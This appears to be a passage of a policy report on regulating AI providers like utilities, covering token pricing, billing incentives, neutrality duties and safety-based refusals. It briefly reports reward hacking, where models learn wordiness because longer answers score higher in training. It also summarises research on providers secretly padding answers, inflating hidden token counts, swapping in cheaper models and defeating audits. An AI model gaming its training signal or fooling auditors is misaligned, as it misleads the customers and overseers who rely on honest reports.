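So far the price has been per million tokens, but a token isn't a fixed quantity like a kilowatt-hour. Aun, Liew and colleagues (2026), in *Token-as-a-Utility*, propose a common unit for selling AI across different models and operators. Such a unit would meet a practical need. They report that China's three mobile operators already sell monthly token allowances that resemble data bundles, and that China's daily token use had passed 140 trillion by March 2026. The invented operator would sell about 4% of that.

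The first difficulty is that models split text into tokens differently. Aun and colleagues counted the tokens in the same 1,012 sentences in 18 languages, using the tokenisers (the programs that do the splitting) of 16 models. Malay needed 1.22 to 1.62 times as many tokens as English. Tamil needed 7.65 times as many with one tokeniser but only 1.47 times as many with another. At a single price per token, a Tamil speaker could therefore pay far more than an English speaker for the same message.

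Tokens also require different amounts of work. A larger model or a longer conversation needs more computing, and the cost depends on how many requests a chip handles together. At each step, the chip has to read the model's weights once for the whole group, plus some separate data for each request. If *n* is the number of requests, *W* the amount of weights to read and *K* the separate data, the work per token is

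*W*/*n* + *K*

With *W* = 10 and *K* = 1, processing ten requests together takes 20 units of work per step, while processing them one at a time takes 110. Aun and colleagues calculated that, on one real model and chip, an output token cost 22.5 times as much when a request ran alone as when it ran with 69 others.

This example proves that no meter can have three desirable properties at once: the charges for separate requests add up to the total bill, a customer's charge doesn't depend on who else is using the service, and the total matches the operator's cost exactly. If a meter has the first two properties, the two groups of requests get equal bills. But one group cost more than five times as much to serve as the other, so the bills can't both match the operator's cost.

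Under the proposal, the operator would charge customers separately for reserved capacity, the work their requests require, and a guaranteed class of quality, much as an electricity company may charge for both the size of a connection and the energy used. The work would be measured in Reference Inference Units (RIUs). One RIU is the work of producing one token with a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, under fixed conditions that include 32 requests running together. Published figures for each model would convert the length of a request and its answer into RIUs. The operator would recover any remaining cost through a separate adjustment, based on how busy the chips had actually been.

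Of the invented operator's $4.0 billion revenue requirement, $2.2 billion pays for assets and doesn't vary with use. If a capacity charge covered that $2.2 billion, the usage price would drop from $2.00 to $0.90 per million tokens.

Aun and colleagues tested the meter on three Nvidia graphics chips. With the reference model, figures that assumed a constant load were wrong by up to 70.5%, while the adjusted figures stayed within 9% of the energy the chips used. The error reached 26% with a second model that uses only part of its network for each token. They then simulated five customers sharing four models. When everyone paid the same price per token, the most overcharged customer paid 7.36 times as much for the same chip time as the most undercharged. The ratio fell to 2.39 with RIUs and to 1.06 after the adjustment for load.

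Reserved capacity was expensive because the team's system could guarantee fast replies only if the capacity it had promised stayed below about 45% of what the chips could produce. The operator could sell the rest without a speed guarantee, but a public service that promised everyone fast replies would need more than twice as many chips as its average output would require.

The tests covered only one set of older chips, small models and one serving program. Much of the billing evidence comes from a simulation in which the rules for evaluating the meter are closely related to those used to design it. Tamil speakers would also still pay more, because the meter counts tokens as each model produces them and only discloses the difference. A regulator that wanted equal prices across languages would have to make other users or taxpayers cover the gap.

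RIUs would help most with benchmarking, because the regulator could compare what two operators charge for the same amount of computing. But RIUs don't measure how useful an answer is. A model that needs twice the computing to solve a problem uses twice as many RIUs, so a cap on the price per RIU would not cap the price of a completed task.

### Prices for businesses that build on the model

Many customers are businesses that resell AI in their own products, so a lower price from the operator may not reach the public. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) analyses this with a mathematical model of one provider and two competing firms, such as makers of legal assistants. The provider sets one price for fine-tuning (training its model further on a firm's own data) and another for inference (running the model). The firms then decide how much data to use, which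 determines the quality of their products, and set their own prices.

The paper examines how the provider's prices respond to stronger competition between the firms and to subsidies for its computing costs. The provider sets its prices freely throughout, so the paper doesn't test a price cap. More price competition between the firms makes the provider charge less for fine-tuning, but its inference price may rise or fall. More competition on quality raises the fine-tuning price, yet consumers always gain.

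Stronger price competition can leave consumers worse off. When firms earn less on each sale, they have less reason to pay for fine-tuning, so their products may get worse as well as cheaper. In the model, consumers lose overall if computing and data preparation are cheap, and gain if they are expensive. Subsidies always help consumers in the model, but the benefit exceeds the public cost only when these inputs are cheap and the subsidy isn't too large.

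According to the equations, firms would use more data and improve their products if the provider had to lower its price for either inference or fine-tuning while the other price stayed the same. But if a regulator capped only the inference price, the provider could raise its fine-tuning price, so the regulator would probably have to control both.

The model can't show how low a cap could safely go because it assumes that answering requests costs the provider nothing and that the foundation model's quality is fixed. In reality, a cap set too low could leave the operator unable to buy chips or pay for a better foundation model, and fine-tuning by its customers might not make up the difference.

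## What does payment by usage encourage an operator to do?

An operator that sells by the token earns more when it bills for more tokens, whatever price the regulator allows. It could pad its answers, overstate the count, run a cheaper model than the customer paid for, or avoid safety measures that reduce its sales. Researchers have shown in experiments that a dishonest provider could do the first three and often go undetected. Tests of real services have mostly covered resellers, which pass requests on to another company's model. None of the studies below shows a leading AI developer cheating its customers.

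### Selling longer answers

Suppose the operator charges $2.00 per million tokens and each extra million costs it $0.50 to produce. If it adds 1,000 unnecessary tokens to each of a billion answers a day, it sells another trillion tokens a day and earns an extra $1.5 million, or about $550 million a year. This assumes it has idle chips. When the chips are busy, padding one customer's answer uses capacity that could have served another customer, so the operator gains little. An operator that has built too much capacity therefore has the strongest reason to pad its answers.

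In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five ways a provider could secretly lengthen its answers, from adding a hidden instruction to retraining the model. On four open-weight models, each method made the average answer more than ten times as long, while accuracy fell by an average of only 1.88 percentage points. Another AI model judged 97% of the answers written under a hidden instruction to be natural. The questions were multiple-choice and needed only short answers, so the same methods would probably lengthen a long report by a much smaller factor.

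The team also devised a test that customers could run themselves. It puts each question to the service twice, the second time with wording that encourages a longer answer. An honest service's second answer is much longer, but a service that already pads its answers has little room to lengthen them. The test flagged seven of 15 third-party services selling access to GPT models. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as conclusive evidence of deliberate padding, because they couldn't see how the services worked. All four services offering the older GPT-4o mini passed. The other eleven mostly sold newer models, which may simply react differently to the extra wording than the small open-weight models the team used to calibrate its test.

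Models also learn to be wordy for reasons unrelated to billing. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, longer answers tend to get higher ratings during training, so models learn to write more even when the extra text adds nothing. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) measures how much longer an answer is than the shortest adequate one. A licence could use a measure like this to limit excess length, and the regulator wouldn't have to prove why the answers were too long.

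Some extra tokens improve an answer because they let a model work through a problem at greater length before it replies. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) analyses a market in which providers choose how much of this extra computation to use, and finds that under current pricing they choose amounts that don't best balance cost and quality. The paper proposes an auction instead, in which providers compete to serve users and the winner's payment depends on the second-best offer.

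Competition limits padding only if customers compare the cost of a finished task, not just the price per token. Under a flat monthly subscription, the same trillion extra tokens would cost the operator $500,000 a day and bring in no extra revenue, so it would instead prefer short answers, tight usage limits and cheaper models.

### Misreporting the meter

An operator can also bill for more tokens than the model produced, without changing the answer. Customers can't easily check the count, because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens while the provider bills for four.

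One safeguard would be to make the provider disclose how likely the model was to choose each token. A customer could then challenge a split that the model would never have produced. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) assigns a similar check to a trusted auditor. Velasco and colleagues proved that a provider can't expect to find the longest believable split in a reasonable time, but they found a simple method that produces profitable ones. They tested the method on answers to 600 prompts from a public site where people compare chatbots.

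The possible overcharge depended on how wide a range of tokens the model could choose from. With a small Llama model, it reached 11.2% when the model could choose from the most likely tokens that together made up 99% of the probability. It fell to 1.8% when that limit was 95% and to 0.28% at 90%. These figures apply to a setting that makes word choice more random, as in creative writing.

Competition could make misreporting more attractive. If an honest provider charges $2.00 per million tokens, a dishonest rival could advertise $1.60, bill for 25% more tokens than it used, and collect the same amount for each answer. It would look cheaper and win customers.

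Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character, since the number of characters doesn't depend on how the provider splits the text into tokens. They prove that if the price of an answer is the sum of the prices of its tokens, only a price based on characters removes the incentive to misreport the split. The provider could set that price to keep its average profit margin, but it would earn less on text that needs many tokens per character. Aun and colleagues warn that when bills ignore differences between languages, operators have a reason to decline languages that are expensive to serve unless other customers cover the cost. Charging by the character also wouldn't discourage padding, since a longer answer has more characters.

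It also wouldn't help with text that customers never see. Providers bill for a model's whole chain of reasoning but often show only the answer or a summary. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation as saying that reasoning tokens "are billed as output tokens". *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the hidden reasoning often takes at least ten times as many tokens as the answer.

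An operator that generated 5,000 hidden tokens for each of a billion answers but reported 6,000 would bill for the same trillion extra tokens as in the padding example. It would earn $2.0 million a day instead of $1.5 million, because it wouldn't have to generate the extra tokens.

CoIn is a proposed audit in which the provider gives a third party coded fingerprints of the hidden reasoning. The auditor checks a sample to confirm the number of tokens and to see whether the reasoning is relevant to the answer. Sun and colleagues tested it by adding several kinds of fake reasoning to DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about subjects such as mathematics, programming and medicine. CoIn detected up to 94.7% of the inflated counts, but only 40.1% when the provider had forged 10% of the tokens. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that a dishonest provider can defeat CoIn and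 two other audits, because they rely on evidence the provider supplies.

Some AI usage bills are wrong. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial gateways, which give customers access to many companies' models through one account. They compared the charges with their own token counts and the published prices, and found discrepancies. Chen and colleagues cite audits of such gateways that found billing deviations of up to 62.8%. A wrong bill can also result from a mistake, such as failing to apply the discount for text the gateway has already processed.

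### Supplying a cheaper model

A provider can also save money by running a smaller model than the customer chose, or a quantised version of the chosen model, which stores the weights less precisely and needs less memory. This temptation exists whether customers pay by usage or by flat subscription, because the savings are the same.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested whether customers could detect a provider replacing a model with its quantised version. They trained classifiers to tell the two versions' answers apart for four models. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing, although in earlier research the same approach had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. A statistical comparison of answers worked better on a large model, but it failed when the provider used the quantised version for only a fifth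 of requests.

Standard ability tests didn't reveal much either. Quantising a large Llama model lowered its score on a broad knowledge test from 78.2% to 77.8%. A customer who can't detect a swap like that may not lose much, but quantising a small Llama model lowered its mathematics score from 20.4% to 15.2%. Cai and colleagues see more promise in secure hardware that can prove which model ran. In their test, it reduced output by less than 3% when the chip handled 64 requests at once. The provider has to agree to install the hardware, but a licence could require this.

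Replacing one model with another is easier to detect. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that repeatedly asks a service to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models have different favourites, so the pattern of choices works as a fingerprint. With 250 requests, which cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, the test had high detection rates for swaps among 16 models. However, it needs a trusted source of the real model for comparison, and a change in the service's settings can cause a false alarm.

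Honest companies can also run the same model differently. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compared the speed, accepted text length and other features of services that host open-weight models, and concluded that a model's name doesn't adequately describe the service. A regulator would therefore need more than a difference in behaviour to prove a substitution.

The strongest field evidence comes from unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", through which resellers claim to provide leading models, including in countries where the developers don't sell them. They tested 24 model connections from three resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service but about 37% through the resellers.

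Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the resellers intended to deceive anyone. Of the 17 such services they identified, 15 had operators who didn't clearly disclose their identity, and four had closed by the time the paper appeared. A licensed company with a known owner would have much more to lose, so the failure rate is weak evidence of how often such a company would cheat.

### Quality that a contract can't specify

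Swapping models is one case of a more general problem with private operators. In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), the economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny asked when a government should run a service itself rather than hire a company. In their model, whoever runs the service can look for ways to cut costs, which may reduce quality, and for ways to improve quality. The contract can't specify either in advance.

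A private company can cut costs without permission and keep the savings, so it has no reason to consider the loss of quality. It has to negotiate with the government to be paid for an improvement, and it gets only part of the benefit. A public manager needs approval for both kinds of change and gains too little from either to try hard. In the model, the private company always has lower costs, but its quality may be better or worse.

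Suppose an AI operator could save $100 million a year by testing new models less thoroughly, but the faults it missed would cost the public $150 million. It would test less unless the contract prevented it. It might also turn down an improvement that cost $30 million and was worth $50 million to the public, because it could negotiate a payment of only $25 million, half the improvement's value.

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny applied their model to prisons, where they worried that companies would save money by hiring less qualified guards and that violence would increase. Unlike prisoners, many AI customers can change supplier, so an operator paid by usage loses sales if its answers get noticeably worse. Payment by usage does nothing to discourage faults that customers can't see or harm to people who aren't customers.

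### Would an operator cut safety to sell more?

Safety measures can reduce sales by blocking requests or delaying new models. If a filter refuses 1% of a billion requests a day, and each answer would have used 1,000 tokens, the operator in the example loses only $15,000 a day. Delaying a model costs far more. At sales of 2,000 trillion tokens a year, the operator takes in $3 billion more than its marginal costs. If a new model would raise sales by 20%, each month of extra testing costs the operator $50 million. The operator is therefore tempted mainly to shorten testing, unless refusals annoy customers so much that they leave.

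American nuclear power provides a test of a similar worry. For decades, regulated utilities ran the reactors and recovered their costs through electricity rates. Starting in the late 1990s, they sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to companies that made their money selling power in wholesale markets. These companies earned nothing from an idle reactor, so they had a reason to keep it running even when it needed repairs.

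The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) that the change was associated with a 10% increase in the electricity reactors produced relative to their capacity. The gain was worth about $2.5 billion a year at wholesale prices, and most of it came from fewer and shorter outages. Ownership also became more concentrated in this period, so companies with experience of running many reactors may account for part of the improvement.

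In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman compared safety at reactors that were sold with safety at those that were not, using records of fires, workers' exposure to radiation, the regulator's enforcement actions and events that could have led to accidents. She found no evidence that safety deteriorated after the sales, and some measures improved even though the reactors were running more. One plausible reason is that good maintenance prevents both accidents and lost output.

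Payment by usage gives an operator a good reason to prevent AI faults that interrupt the service, including crashes and some kinds of cyberattack. The operator in the example would lose about $8 million for each day offline. Payment by usage does not give it the same reason to prevent misuse. If a customer uses the model to commit fraud or help design a weapon, the operator has already been paid for the answer and can keep selling tokens.

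The nuclear companies also worked under strict supervision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, kept its inspectors at the plants after the sales and could order a reactor to shut down. Hausman's findings therefore don't show that payment by sales would be safe without such a regulator. Her data also covered relatively minor incidents, because serious accidents are too rare to measure this way. She could have missed a small increase in the risk of a disaster, which may be the most important risk for AI.

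### Separating income from sales

Electricity regulators have long dealt with a version of the padding problem. They wanted utilities to help customers save energy, but every unit a customer saved reduced the utility's profit. Their solution was decoupling, which California introduced for electricity in 1982. The regulator decides how much income the utility needs to cover its fixed costs and allowed return. If sales bring in more than that, the utility lowers later prices to give back the excess, and if they bring in less, it raises later prices to make up the difference.

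The invented AI operator has a revenue requirement of $4.0 billion at sales of 2,000 trillion tokens. Its marginal cost is $0.50 per million tokens, so $1.0 billion of the requirement varies with sales and $3.0 billion is fixed. If the operator sells 2,200 trillion tokens at $2.00 per million, it collects $4.4 billion. Under decoupling it may keep the fixed $3.0 billion plus $1.1 billion to cover the cost of producing the tokens, so it owes its customers the remaining $300 million, which is all it gained from the extra sales.

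The effect on the other temptations depends on how the regulator covers the cost of producing tokens. It could pay a standard $0.50 per million tokens or reimburse the operator's audited costs. The table shows what the operator would gain per million tokens, assuming customers don't notice and leave. The cheaper model costs $0.20 per million tokens to run.

| What the operator does | $2.00 per million tokens | Flat subscription | Decoupling with a standard $0.50 | Decoupling with audited costs |
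|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pads its answers | +$1.50 | −$0.50 | $0 | $0 |
| Bills for tokens it never produced | +$2.00 | $0 | +$0.50 | $0 |
| Secretly runs the cheaper model | +$0.30 | +$0.30 | +$0.30 | $0 |

Using audited costs removes all three gains, but also the reward for honest savings.

Decoupling would also entitle the operator to its $3.0 billion even if customers left because its answers had become worse. Some electricity and gas regulators allow a fixed amount of revenue per customer, which rewards a utility for keeping customers but not for selling more to each one. AI customers range from households to software companies that use millions of times as much, so a regulator would need separate amounts for different groups. It would also have to raise the allowance when growing demand required more chips, or the operator would have little reason to buy them.

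Competition is the biggest obstacle to full decoupling. Suppose sales fell by a quarter, to 1,500 trillion tokens. At $2.00 per million, the operator would collect $3.0 billion, $750 million less than its allowance. To recover the shortfall the following year, it would have to charge $3.00 per million even if sales fell no further. As under cost-of-service regulation, such an increase would drive more customers to rivals, so full decoupling would suit only an operator with an exclusive service.

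Competing operators could get part of the benefit from a separate capacity charge. At the $0.90 usage price from the earlier example, the trillion extra tokens would earn $400,000 a day instead of $1.5 million.

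## Whom would an operator have to serve, and when could it refuse?

An operator that earns its money from usage normally wants to serve anyone who can pay. But it may want to refuse a customer that competes with its own products, and it may have good reason to refuse one that could use the model to do serious harm. An AI licence would have to forbid refusals meant to block competitors while still allowing those meant to prevent serious harm.

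Two of the old utility duties, the duty to serve and the ban on unreasonable discrimination, limit refusals. Neither works well alone. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* points out that a company that must serve everyone but can set its own prices can quote an unwelcome customer a price the customer can't afford. The ban on discrimination alone would still let a company refuse everyone, since it would be treating them all alike.

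American communications law adopted these ideas early. *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (Ramzanali, 2026), given to a US Senate subcommittee, describes the 1846 bylaws of Samuel Morse's telegraph company, which promised to serve customers in order of arrival, "without regard to sex, wealth, or station". Government messages could go first in a great public emergency. In 1879 Connecticut extended its telegraph law to the telephone, then three years old, by adding the words "or telephone". A legislature could extend such a law to AI operators in almost as few words, but it would still have to decide which customers count as alike.

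Lawyers call customers "similarly situated" if no difference between them justifies different treatment. Suppose two companies make legal assistants with the same model, and each buys ten billion tokens a month on the same service plan. The provider couldn't give one of them faster replies just because it owns shares in that company. It could offer a lower price to a company that accepts slow replies at busy times, because that company costs less to serve. Ramzanali and Rajan note that OpenAI's start-up fund has invested in Harvey, a legal technology company that uses OpenAI's models, and that no law stops OpenAI from favouring it.

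### Windsurf and the neutrality proposal

By April 2025 the coding start-up Windsurf was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, and OpenAI was negotiating to buy it for $3 billion. The press reported a deal in early May. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice before cutting off its access to some Claude models.

Anthropic said that it was saving capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, was more direct, saying "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also had a competing product, Claude Code. It had cut off Windsurf, a customer, over a sale to OpenAI that was never completed. Another company, Cognition, eventually bought Windsurf.

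Ramzanali and Rajan turned their neutrality rule into a draft statute, borrowing its main clause from the Communications Act of 1934. Its ban on "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" would cover price, speed, access, reliability and the versions of a model offered. Providers couldn't give scarce computing power to their own affiliates first, charge customers for switching to another model, or use an app maker's confidential business information to compete with it. They would have to publish their prices, service quality policies and grounds for denying service.

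Operators may in practice give priority to their affiliates. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a Federal Trade Commission investigation that found a large cloud company had pushed a start-up down the queue for leading chips to serve a model developer that was its partner.

Under the draft, providers could still refuse companies that foreign adversaries control and those on certain government security lists. Ramzanali and Rajan also want an exception for misuse, but their wording doesn't quite achieve it. The draft says that nothing in it requires a provider to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Read literally, this frees providers from a duty to stop fraud but doesn't let them refuse fraudsters, which was presumably the aim. A court might rely on the word "unreasonable" to allow such refusals, but a legislature should fix the clause.

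The draft also defines a foundation model so broadly that an ordinary spam filter might qualify, and it sets no minimum size for providers. It does not impose a full duty to serve, so a provider that stopped selling its model to all outside companies would probably still comply.

Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have protected Windsurf. That depends on whether a customer about to be bought by a rival is similarly situated to other customers, which the draft leaves open. If ownership by a competitor justified different treatment, the rule would not protect the customers most likely to need it.

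A harder case arose in August 2026, after Elon Musk's company SpaceX bought the maker of Cursor, another coding tool. OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying models to Cursor. It proposed 12 November as the end date and said it would not provide any new models before then. The notice period of about eleven weeks was the longest the contract allowed.

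OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had broken them. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, xAI had used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own. But xAI also competes with OpenAI, so pulling the models from Cursor could serve OpenAI's competitive interests as well as security.

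Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said his company had trusted OpenAI "to be neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He also said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. Users could still connect their own OpenAI accounts or reach the models through a cloud company. Losing one supplier was therefore much less serious for Cursor than it might be for a business built on a single model, though any duty to serve would have to protect both kinds of business.

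### How would a regulator detect worse service?

An operator could hurt a rival without cutting it off, by answering its requests a little more slowly or holding back a useful feature. In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson and Celani (2026) propose three duties to prevent this, which they call "Neutral Inference". A provider would have to give outside customers the same quality of service as its own products get, keep records of how its assistant chooses among companies' tools, and offer non-discriminatory terms to similar buyers.

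An auditor would send matching requests through the provider's own product and through its API, then compare the results. Besanson and Celani suggest investigating a gap of more than about 15% in the slowest response times or the rate of refused requests, if it lasts for a week without a documented reason. If the provider's assistant answers 95% of requests within 2.0 seconds, and a rival's assistant using the API answers 95% within 2.4 seconds, the provider would have to explain the 20% gap if it lasted a week. The explanation might be innocent, for example that the provider runs its assistant in the same building as the model.

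Besanson (2026), in a companion paper also called *The Inference Bottleneck*, works out mathematically when discrimination pays. A provider that also sells its own app gains by giving rivals worse service if

*α* × *m* × *u* × (1 − *u* + *s*) > *p* × *ρ* × *η* / *q*

The left side is the provider's gain from winning customers for its own app. It depends on how much the model service affects an app's quality (*α*), the provider's profit margin on its app (*m*), its app's market share (*u*) and each rival's share (*s*). The right side is the API revenue the provider loses when rivals leave. It depends on the API price (*p*), the chance that a rival stays in the market (*ρ*), how strongly that chance responds to service quality (*η*) and the quality rivals receive (*q*).

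Under the formula, a lower API price *p* makes rivals less valuable as customers, so a price cap gives the operator more reason to discriminate against them. A licence that capped the price would therefore need a stronger rule on equal service.

Besanson's numbers are much less useful than the formula. He puts the quality gap at Google at about 0.27 on a scale from zero to one, but with the values he lists for Google, the formula can't give more than about 0.08, whatever the company's market share. His central estimate of the annual harm from discrimination, $66 billion, is based on an assumed loss per user, which ranges from about $8 to $25 across his estimates. He calls the $66 billion figure illustrative, and it shouldn't count at all in deciding whether to regulate.

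His proposal is narrower than Ramzanali and Rajan's. The duties would apply only to a provider that competes with customers who depend on it and can't easily switch, and only after evidence of discrimination. That would spare small companies, but a start-up could go out of business while the regulator collected the evidence. American antitrust law offers little help in the meantime, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) made judges reluctant to force one company to deal with another.

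### Should operators be allowed to own the apps?

Under equal-treatment rules, the operator still has a reason to discriminate, and the regulator has to catch it. Structural separation removes that reason by keeping the operator out of businesses that use its service. The Hepburn Act of 1906, for example, generally barred American railways from carrying goods from companies in which they had a stake, so they had nothing to gain by favouring one shipper.

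Narechania and Sitaraman would apply the same idea to AI, above all by separating cloud computing from models and applications. They think separation is easier to enforce than an equal-treatment rule, because the regulator only has to check whether a company owns a forbidden business. Under an equal-treatment rule, the regulator has to monitor the company's behaviour or wait for complaints from businesses that may be afraid to accuse their main supplier. Narechania and Sitaraman would also keep the duties of equal access, because a separated company could still pick its customers or overcharge them.

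Their main proposal would force Amazon, Google and Microsoft to choose between the cloud business and the layers above it. If the rule covered partial stakes, as the Hepburn Act did, Amazon and Google couldn't host Anthropic's models while they owned shares in it. But the rule wouldn't have helped Windsurf, since Anthropic rents its computing power. Helping Windsurf would have required a rule separating models from applications, which would disrupt the developers' business much more. By Besanson's figures, ChatGPT brings in about two-thirds of OpenAI's revenue.

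Besanson treats separation as a last resort because it destroys economies of scope, the savings a company makes by doing several things together. For example, the same chips can serve a company's own app and its outside customers at different times of day, and profits from the app can pay for training the next model. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that a regulator might let companies keep chips and cloud computing together if that improved the service.

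Americans had a similar argument about breaking up the Bell System, which controlled more than 85% of local telephone service and 82% of the equipment market. Its profits paid for Bell Laboratories, whose researchers won several Nobel Prizes, and many people feared that a break-up would end this work. Lawrence, in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, cites patent research that found that the rate and variety of innovation in the industry rose after the break-up, and that Bell Laboratories produced no fewer high-quality patents. The local companies bought 92% of their equipment from Bell's own manufacturer in 1982, but only 58% four years later.

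This is good evidence that a regulator shouldn't take a company's warnings about innovation at face value. It is weaker evidence about separating models from applications, because AT&T, Bell's parent company, kept its equipment maker and long-distance business and gave up local networks that changed slowly, while an AI developer would have to give up the product through which it learns what its users need.

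### Refusing customers for safety

The public may want operators to refuse more customers when capabilities are dangerous, though the concern so far has been that they refuse too many. In September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its safety rules. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full version. The version on general sale refuses advanced cyber requests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, but the company plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

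A traditional duty to serve would make this arrangement unlawful unless the duty had an exception. Unlike an electricity company, an AI operator has to ask what its customers plan to do with its service, because the skill that helps a hospital find a security flaw in its network can also help a criminal break in.

Refusal has drawbacks too, since attackers may find another tool while the hospital goes without. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* promises more support and access for cyber defenders who work for American governments. A regulator would want to know whether private hospitals and banks with the same need could get the same help, and whether a security company that competes with the operator could.

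Besanson suggests three tests for telling a safety restriction from a commercial one. The operator should publish its reasons, admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and explain what would have to change before wider release. He applies the tests to Claude Mythos Preview, which as of April 2026 Anthropic had offered to only about a dozen partners because of the model's cyber capabilities. He concludes that the restriction passed, partly because the partners included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic.

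Those tests cover a whole programme, but a customer also needs a way to challenge an individual decision. A licence could allow refusals under four conditions:

| Condition | What the licence could require | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Published grounds | The operator refuses only for reasons it has listed in advance, such as unlawful use, unpaid bills, security threats or lack of capacity | A new threat may not fit the list |
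| Equal treatment | It applies each ground in the same way to rivals, affiliates and everyone else | Auditors must see who applied as well as who got in |
| Reasons | It tells the customer which ground applies, and gives notice unless delay would be dangerous | Detailed reasons can teach attackers how to avoid detection |
| Appeal | An independent reviewer sees the full evidence and can restore the service | The reviewer may let in a dangerous user |

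Under these conditions, Anthropic couldn't have used OpenAI's possible purchase of Windsurf as a reason to cut Windsurf off. If Anthropic really lacked capacity, it would have had to ration similar customers too. OpenAI would have a better case against Cursor, because it could point to a broken agreement. But it would have to show that it treated customers with similar records the same way, and that closer monitoring wouldn't have been enough.

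The conditions should also cover indirect customers. Ramzanali and Rajan report that in January 2026 Anthropic restricted xAI's use of its models through Cursor. A licence that protected only direct customers would have given xAI no right to an explanation or an appeal.

Appeals are hard to design for the most dangerous capabilities. Suppose 10,000 people apply for full cyber access and 100 of them are criminals. The operator's screening stops 90 of the criminals but also rejects 5% of the honest applicants, or 495 people. About 85% of the people it rejects are therefore honest, which is a strong argument for allowing appeals. Now suppose all 585 rejected applicants appeal, and the reviewer admits 80% of the honest ones and 10% of the criminals. Another 396 honest people get access, but the number of criminals with access rises from 10 to 19.

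Serving the extra criminals might be acceptable for an ordinary chatbot, but it probably isn't for a model that can attack a power grid. The burden of proof could therefore depend on the capability, with operators having to justify refusing ordinary service and applicants for a dangerous capability having to show that they need it and can handle it safely. The regulator should decide which capabilities are dangerous, because an operator could otherwise avoid its duty to serve by calling its best model dangerous.

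### People who can't afford the service

A right to buy AI at the regulated price is worth little to someone who can't afford it. Utilities often offer a lifeline tariff, a lower price for poorer households or for the first units that everyone uses. Lifeline tariffs treat customers differently, so a licence that bans unreasonable discrimination should explicitly allow them.

Suppose the invented operator gives 10 million people a million free tokens each per month. That comes to 120 trillion tokens a year, or 6% of its sales of 2,000 trillion. At $2.00 per million tokens, they would cost $240 million. If the operator recovered that money from the other 94% of its sales, the price of those tokens would rise by about 13 cents per million.

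That assumes these people would otherwise have paid. If they would have bought nothing and the operator has idle chips, the extra tokens cost only $0.50 per million to produce. The total falls to $60 million, or 3 cents per million on its existing sales.

A free allowance measured in tokens could cover fewer tasks if newer models use more tokens per task. A million tokens would cover 100 tasks at 10,000 tokens each, but only 20 at 50,000. The regulator could instead define the allowance as a number of typical tasks and update it as models change.

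If only one of several competing operators had to add 13 cents to its price, it would lose some customers to the others. American telecoms law solves this with a universal service fund. Phone companies pay a share of their interstate and international revenue into the fund, and most pass the charge on to their customers. The money supports rural networks, schools, libraries, rural health care and Lifeline, which normally takes up to $9.25 a month off a poorer household's phone or internet bill.

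Opponents argued that Congress had unlawfully given its taxing power to the Federal Communications Commission, which sets the charge, and to the private company that helps run the fund. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the US Supreme Court rejected the challenge 6–3, holding that Congress had given the commission enough guidance about which services to support and how much to raise. Congress could probably create a similar fund for AI with comparable limits, but it would need to pass a new law because the existing one covers telecommunications.

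The telecoms fund also shows the danger of charging too narrow a group. As the revenue it draws on has shrunk, the charge has risen to more than a third of that revenue. A levy on AI sales could have the same problem if large customers avoided it by running open-weight models on their own machines.

### Governments that arrange access for everyone

Some governments are trying to give people AI access without first creating a utility. Under Malta's agreement with OpenAI, people who complete a University of Malta course get a year of ChatGPT Plus, the company's basic paid plan. TechRadar's *OpenAI is giving everyone in this country free access to ChatGPT Plus* says about 575,000 people could benefit. South Korea's government opened bidding in July for a free chatbot and an AI agent for public services, according to Stan (2026) in *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*.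 OpenAI's agreement with the US General Services Administration helps government offices rather than citizens.

| | Malta | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | People who complete the course | All 52 million citizens | Federal, state, local and tribal governments |
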